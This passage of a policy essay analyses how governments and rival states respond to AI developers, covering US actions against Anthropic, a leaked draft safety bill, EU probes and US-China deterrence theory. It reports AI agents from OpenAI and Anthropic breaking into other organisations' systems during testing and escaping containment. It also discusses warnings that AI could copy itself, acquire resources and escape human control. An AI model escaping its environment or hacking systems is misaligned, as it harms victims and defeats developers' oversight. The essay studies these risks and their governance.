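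The organisational model explains an earlier episode better. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government used export-control law because it had no law specifically on AI safety. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks.

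The administration that rejected a slowdown in September had imposed a much tougher restriction in June. Officials could legally restrict one company's product but had no legal tool for setting the pace of a whole industry. An analyst who looked only at Trump's opinion of regulation would have missed this difference.

### Congress after the elections

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which they will take over in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI should top the agenda on the first day, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release.

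A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Trump has said he is "100% in favor" of "Super Intelligence", which MeriTalk explains is his administration's name for AI. Suppose a pause bill has an 80 percent chance of passing the House, then a 40 percent chance of getting 60 Senate votes, then a 25 percent chance of being signed or surviving a veto. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 8 percent.

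National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that supporters of new AI rules could improve their chances by attaching the rules to spending or defence bills that Congress has to pass. These supporters also have some Republican allies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

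Democrats still disagree about what they want, with proposals ranging from technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. Congress has not settled whether federal rules should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hearings and subpoenas are easier than legislation because committee leaders can use them without the president's consent.

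Company A most wants a law that makes B delay too, but hundreds of people must agree to pass one, while a single department can issue an order against A alone.

### A draft bill and its critics

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill on AI safety, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

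The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from safety advocates, whom an analyst might have expected to welcome it, rather than from opponents of regulation. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules at all. He and others objected that the draft would override important state laws in exchange for weak federal powers. It would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

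The advocates were comparing the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from the summer that gave the government stronger powers to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. Anthropic's draft might have pleased more of them if they had compared it with having no federal law. To predict support for a proposal, an analyst needs to know what each party thinks it could get otherwise. In this case, public alarm had raised the advocates' hopes since the summer.

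Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also judged Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but called it "pretty reasonable". He noted that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse after the events of February and June. Under its draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one on its own.

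Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some members of Congress would not support a bill without limits on state regulation. He promised to revise that part, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Lotz reported that by 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have influenced him, but so may the elections, because Democrats also generally want federal rules to set a minimum.

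### Reports of break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A rational regulator would be lenient with companies that reported such incidents if it mainly wanted to hear about future ones, but would punish the failure if it mainly wanted companies to take more care. The organisational model predicts that the regulator would ask for information, assess the replies and then decide whether to open a case.

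The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has so far followed that routine. In October, it asked both companies about the incidents. It sent each company two requests in total and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed the requests but not the planned proceedings.

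The outcome is uncertain partly because the break-ins happened during testing, and the EU's AI Act exempts some research. But the act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them and to report serious incidents. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The bargaining model also includes pressure from Washington, since Trump has threatened to retaliate over European action against American technology companies. Such threats have had mixed results. When the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025, many observers suspected that it had kept the fines low to avoid a quarrel. It later fined Google €2.95 billion anyway (Kirkwood, 2026, *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025*).

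American politicians responded to the incidents more softly. The September accord recommends that companies ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this clause to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

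### Parties missing from the list

In these cases, the US government blacklisted a supplier, used export law against a model and signed a voluntary accord, while European officials asked about the conduct of two American companies. None of these main responses was among the options analysed earlier, in which Company A's home government could make the delay compulsory, subsidise B or tighten chip exports.

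A list of government departments would also have missed some of the people who mattered. The June order reportedly followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could get around the models' safeguards (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Judges reached different conclusions about the supply-chain label, and the loudest objections to Anthropic's bill came from people who share its stated aim. Company A could look for such parties by asking who might complain to each agency, who could sue, and which of its allies might feel betrayed.

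There are only four cases, and Anthropic is involved in all of them. Three took place under one US administration within a single year. The cases may also have influenced each other, since the February quarrel could have affected both the June order and the October draft. They can add to a list of possible government responses, but they are not enough to estimate how often a government punishes a company that slows down or reports an accident.

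### The price of candour

Two of the cases suggest that openness can hurt a company. The Commission began its inquiry after the companies themselves described the break-ins. In the defence case, the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. A company watching both cases might write vaguer reports and keep its restrictions secret.

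There is still a good case for penalties. A fine would punish the developer for the poor containment that let an agent escape, and the victims of a break-in suffer the same harm whether or not the developer reports it. If reporting guaranteed immunity, a careless developer could save money on security and report each accident, while more careful rivals paid for proper containment.

A regulator can try to set fines so that companies both take care and report their failures. Suppose a company that hides a break-in has a 20 percent chance of being caught and having to pay €300 million. Hiding a break-in therefore costs €60 million on average, so the company will report it only if the fine for a reported break-in is lower. Suppose also that better containment costs €10 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 30 to 10 percent. The improvement pays for itself only if a break-in would cost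 the company more than €50 million (10/0.2).

Leaving aside lost customers and reputation, a fine of between €50 million and €60 million for a reported break-in is high enough that the company pays to prevent break-ins and low enough that it reports the ones that still happen. If the regulator raised the fine for concealment to €500 million, hiding a break-in would cost the company €100 million on average, and the fine for a reported one could be anywhere between €50 million and €100 million.

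The chance of discovery is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it varies with the incident. Hugging Face could have noticed the attack on its own systems, but if an agent escapes its test environment without reaching anyone else's computers, only the developer may know. If the chance of discovery were 2 percent, a developer that hid the escape would pay €6 million on average under the original fine for concealment, so any larger fine for reporting it would encourage developers to hide it. Regulators who want to hear about near misses may therefore have to keep fines for reported ones very low, even if they punish actual break-ins heavily.

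## How rival states respond to each other

No authority can make a great power keep a promise to slow down, whereas a company that breaks one may have to answer to a court, a regulator or its shareholders. Each state therefore has to judge whether its rival will keep its promises, and protect itself in case it has judged wrongly. States also have more ways to respond than companies do.

| | If the rival speeds up | If the rival slows down | If the rival proposes limits |
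|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | Speed up too | Slow down too | Accept the same limits |
| **Negotiate** | Offer a joint slowdown | Ask what would make it last | Bargain over whom the limits bind |
| **Verify** | Track its chips and data centres | Check that its machines are idle | Demand inspections before signing |
| **Hide** | Move projects to secret sites | Keep going out of sight | Sign and cheat |
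| **Steal** | Copy its models to keep up | Copy the models it has shelved | Spy to learn whether it will comply |
| **Coerce** | Sabotage the project or cut off supplies | Threaten trouble if it resumes | Withhold supplies until the terms improve |

A state can respond to a rival in several ways at once. Soviet spies inside the American atomic bomb project reported on its progress and passed on designs, which helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. Moscow copied the project and did not try to sabotage it, whereas a much-discussed theory predicts that a state trailing in a race to superintelligence would choose sabotage.

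### Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will attack the data centres or power supplies needed to build it. They expect each state to anticipate such attacks and hold back from building superintelligence. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

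Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims, with the United States ahead and China as the saboteur. It draws on critiques by people at RAND and two other research institutes, and on a reply by Hendrycks and a colleague.

The first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. A small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, and a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China. Critics answer that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, because a state can cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough to retaliate. But the theory depends on what Beijing believes, so China could still be afraid. An objection that is harder to answer is that many influential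 people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see no reason to act until it was too late. Delaney gives this claim a probability of about 70 percent.

The second claim is that China would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months. Its attacks could range from hacking a training run to cutting cables, killing researchers, firing missiles and, at the extreme, setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. China would first have to know what to hit. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, China could easily find its targets, but it would also have less to fear, because a state that can steal each new model may never fall far behind. Theft is also much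 less likely than sabotage to start a war. China might still lag because it has fewer chips to run the stolen models.

Critics also point out that nobody can say when sabotage should begin, because a developer can enlarge its training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Defenders of the theory reply that vague threats can deter too, and that China could reveal its limits by starting with small cyberattacks. I find this reply only partly convincing, because a secretly hacked training run may look like an accident or a criminal's work, and Washington would then learn less about what China will not tolerate.

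MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threatening state would have to strike first, against something its rival calls ordinary business, rather than retaliate for an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over such activity, though they think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

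Beijing's decision whether to launch a cyberattack would depend on *q*, the probability it assigned to losing its power if the American project went ahead. Suppose it values that loss at −100 and a nuclear war at −150, and that an attack would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. The attack would then prevent an expected loss of 50*q* and add an expected loss of 15, so it would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 30 percent. If the chance of war were 20 percent, *q* would have to exceed 60 percent. Delaney puts the probability of the second claim at about 60 percent.

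The third claim, also at about 60 percent, is that the United States would back down. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and Beijing might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing or refuse to look weak. They could also move training underground or spread it over many sites, though either would be slow and expensive.

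Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. The estimate is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the theory to fail.

Delaney notes that to make MAIM work, the United States might build its data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and might avoid using the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe its AI projects and interfere with them. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and other states to steal dangerous models.

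### Why winning the race might not help

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges the case for an American race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive.

If both assumptions hold, China has good reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing rules this out. It might also hold back if it did not know about the project, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres, or if it expected to win the race itself, which would mean that the United States might lose.

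Even if the project survives, its system could escape control, and a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. The system would have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage before others caught up, and it would be hardest to control during that period. If control held, the few people directing the system would still have more power than American democracy could easily restrain.

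Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, also called an assurance game. Their argument assumes that AI could provide a decisive advantage, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects only gradual economic gains. It also doesn't show that one country can safely hold back if the other doesn't.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead in AI could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China lets the lead grow without attacking and the US government is willing to use the lead for safety. President Trump's statements give little sign that his administration would do so.

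### What Washington and Beijing say they want

In June 2025, Beall (2025) told Congress that the United States was in two races with China, the familiar one for commercial, military and political advantage and another for superintelligence. A state can take part in the first without the second, but its chips and engineers are useful in both, so its rival can't easily tell whether it is also pursuing superintelligence.

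President Trump talks mostly about the United States being ahead in AI. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by a year or more and that China wanted to stop American progress because of that lead. The two governments also agreed at the summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

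They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These statements are compatible, since Trump could accept limits that don't shrink the American lead.

American policy is less consistent than Trump's language. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. Bessent has complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some of Nvidia's chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Of Allison's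 three models, the one in which officials bargain seems to fit best.

Chinese officials say they want to spread AI through the economy and keep it under control. At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said it was speeding up work on laws covering AI from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the briefing, adds that companies would get a transition period and that China would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. Wang also asked other countries for more mutual trust and help in dealing with risks.

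Two weeks later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

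CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the warning to a 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, which said AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's framework now also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

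Chinese officials therefore know the argument that AI could escape control, as the game-theoretic models require. The documents don't show how likely officials think this is, and officials emphasise other dangers. In September the foreign ministry's spokesman criticised "fearmongering" in response to American calls for a slowdown, while the state security minister wrote that American AI models threatened China's critical infrastructure. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that scientists help shape Chinese policy and that Beijing does not fully control the country's companies.

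The US and Chinese governments both know enough to play the game in the models, but neither has stated preferences that closely match the models' payoffs. If the United States paused alone, the Chinese texts suggest that China would probably keep putting AI into factories and offices, rather than pause too or start racing to build superintelligence. It might catch up with the United States even without trying to.

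### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Most of the specialists cited here doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argues that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost the entire story of such a race. An introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* says China's leadership so far seems to prefer practical uses of AI. In the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a China specialist contrasts a similar preference with the American focus on machines that could do almost anything a person can.

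CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises a news report on Alibaba publicly embracing superintelligence as a goal. A year later, jacquesthibs noted that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI a very plain idea. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. I think the evidence supports the sceptics about the Chinese state but is less informative about the companies, which could start a race without a government order, as American companies did.

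Washington would learn more from China's behaviour than from its speeches. A state racing for superintelligence would probably concentrate its best chips in a few places, stop its leading researchers from publishing, and keep its strongest models secret. Rendall and colleagues observe that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared in AI. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many leading models, which makes little sense in a secret race, although they could be holding back better ones.

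One of these signs has begun to change. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and computing clusters, to its list of restricted exports. *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, reports the commerce ministry as saying that attackers could use these technologies against critical infrastructure, and that they could endanger humanity in malicious hands. The proposal exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. It could be a first step towards secrecy, a safety measure, or a response to American controls. A ban on publishing new model weights would be much stronger evidence of a race.

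### Chip controls as a test of prediction

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. China's response shows how well a planner could have predicted a rival's behaviour. A buyer cut off from a vital product can make its own, manage with less, use the product in another country, or retaliate by withholding something the seller needs.

China has done or tried all four. In May 2026 the planning agency said it was guiding Chinese developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips, according to etnet's *發改委：出台配套文件加快人工智能落地，加快建設具身智能訓練基礎設施*. Developers have also learned to do more with each chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but needs far less computing than that suggests because it uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, less than 4 percent. 周 (2026) gives these figures in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*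 and reports that using such Chinese models costs a fraction of what comparable American ones cost, in some cases less than a tenth.

The controls probably made efficiency more urgent for Chinese developers, but all developers want cheaper models, so some of this work would have happened anyway. It also helps China less, relative to the United States, than it seems to, because American developers can copy the efficient designs that Chinese developers publish and run them on more chips.

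Chinese companies also used American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop them. Head Topics reports that exporters now need licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

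China's strongest reply was to impose sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers worldwide need and whose supply China dominates. It did so in October 2025, after the United States announced in late September that it was extending its technology controls to affiliates of Chinese companies. By the end of October each side had agreed to suspend its measure for a year, according to the Greek site Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. CBS News describes the rare-earth controls as a response to tariffs, so the technology rule may not have been the only cause. The wider truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

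Anyone listing a blocked buyer's options in 2022 could have included all of these replies, and China had restricted rare-earth exports before. Yet after the first controls, Washington took three years to address affiliates and another year to tighten its rules on foreign data centres. Officials may have foreseen both routes and judged that closing them would cost American companies too much. The affiliates rule is harder to defend as a plan, because Washington suspended it within about six weeks. An action-and-reaction drill that ended with China's move would have tested whether the United States could keep the rule in place once rare-earth shipments stopped.

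People still disagree about whether the controls have worked. 周 argues that the gap between the two countries' best models keeps narrowing, while Trump claims that the United States leads "by a lot". Both have reasons to say so, and both could be right if a large gap is shrinking. Neither claim shows what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe how China would have done if it had bought chips freely since 2022. Delaney's point about theft suggests that the controls have one lasting benefit, since a country short of chips can do less with a stolen model.

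The controls also harm safety. 青原 says repeated export controls have reduced trust between the major powers, making it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. The complaint serves China's interests, but Washington should still expect Beijing to act on it.

### When a safety proposal looks like a trick

China and the United States have each suspected the other of using AI safety to gain ground. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in AI and also proposed restricting China's access to chips. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accused some in Washington of using fears about AI as a pretext for tighter chip controls. Less than two weeks later, Trump said that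 China wanted to hold America back.

Rivals can reasonably suspect that a leader's proposal for an equal slowdown is self-serving, even when it isn't. An equal slowdown keeps the leader in front, so a leader that fears AI and a leader that only wants to stay ahead would both propose one. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it be used as a pretext for entrenching American labs. China's proposals invite the same suspicion, because a country that trails has an interest in rules that bind the leader. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi promoted a world AI organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai, while the United States rejected regulation through international bodies.

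As with companies, a rival learns more from a step that requires giving up a lot than from one that requires giving up little. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington mainly fears AI and a 70 percent chance that it mainly wants to keep its lead. If a fearful government would propose an equal slowdown 90 percent of the time and one protecting its lead would do so 60 percent of the time, the proposal would raise Beijing's estimate that Washington mainly fears AI only to 39 percent. Washington could instead offer to stop first and let Chinese inspectors confirm that the largest American data centres are idle. If a fearful government would make that offer 40 percent of the time and one protecting its lead would do so 2 percent of the time, the offer would raise Beijing's estimate to about 90 percent.

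China could make offers that require similar sacrifices, such as letting foreign inspectors count its chips or promising not to use rare earths as leverage in disputes over AI rules. Domestic restrictions can require sacrifices too. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished writing rules. But those rules covered generative AI services in general, so the delay is better evidence that Beijing can hold back its companies than that it fears superintelligence.

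Promises about a future superintelligence are harder to make believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such a system to destroy them. One way is to *tie its hands*, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. This works only if even the most aggressive American government would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. If breaking it would bring a gain of 100 and a reputational loss of 20, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

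Patell and Guest give two reasons why it is especially difficult for a country to make credible promises about how it will use AI. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country made far richer and stronger by superintelligence. Governments also change, so Beijing could trust one US president and still worry about the next. It is therefore more useful to remove the option of breaking the promise. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or build limits into its hardware. China would need some way to check that nobody had trained a second model without these rules or limits.

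The United States may be able to prevent sabotage without removing all of Beijing's doubts. In the earlier example, Beijing would sabotage an American project only if it put the chance of losing its power above 30 percent. If its estimate starts at 40 percent, measures that lower it to 25 percent would be enough.

Inspections would help, but they could reveal secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation looks doubtful in 2026, when American companies use their commercial models to speed up their own research. Rendall and colleagues say that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would make counting chips less useful.

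青原 proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects would build working relationships, but they would reveal little about either side's aims, because a government determined to win an AI race could join them while giving up almost nothing. The new incident channel could reveal more. A government that promptly used it to report that one of its own country's AI systems had escaped would give its rival embarrassing and useful information, which a government interested only in its lead would prefer to keep secret.
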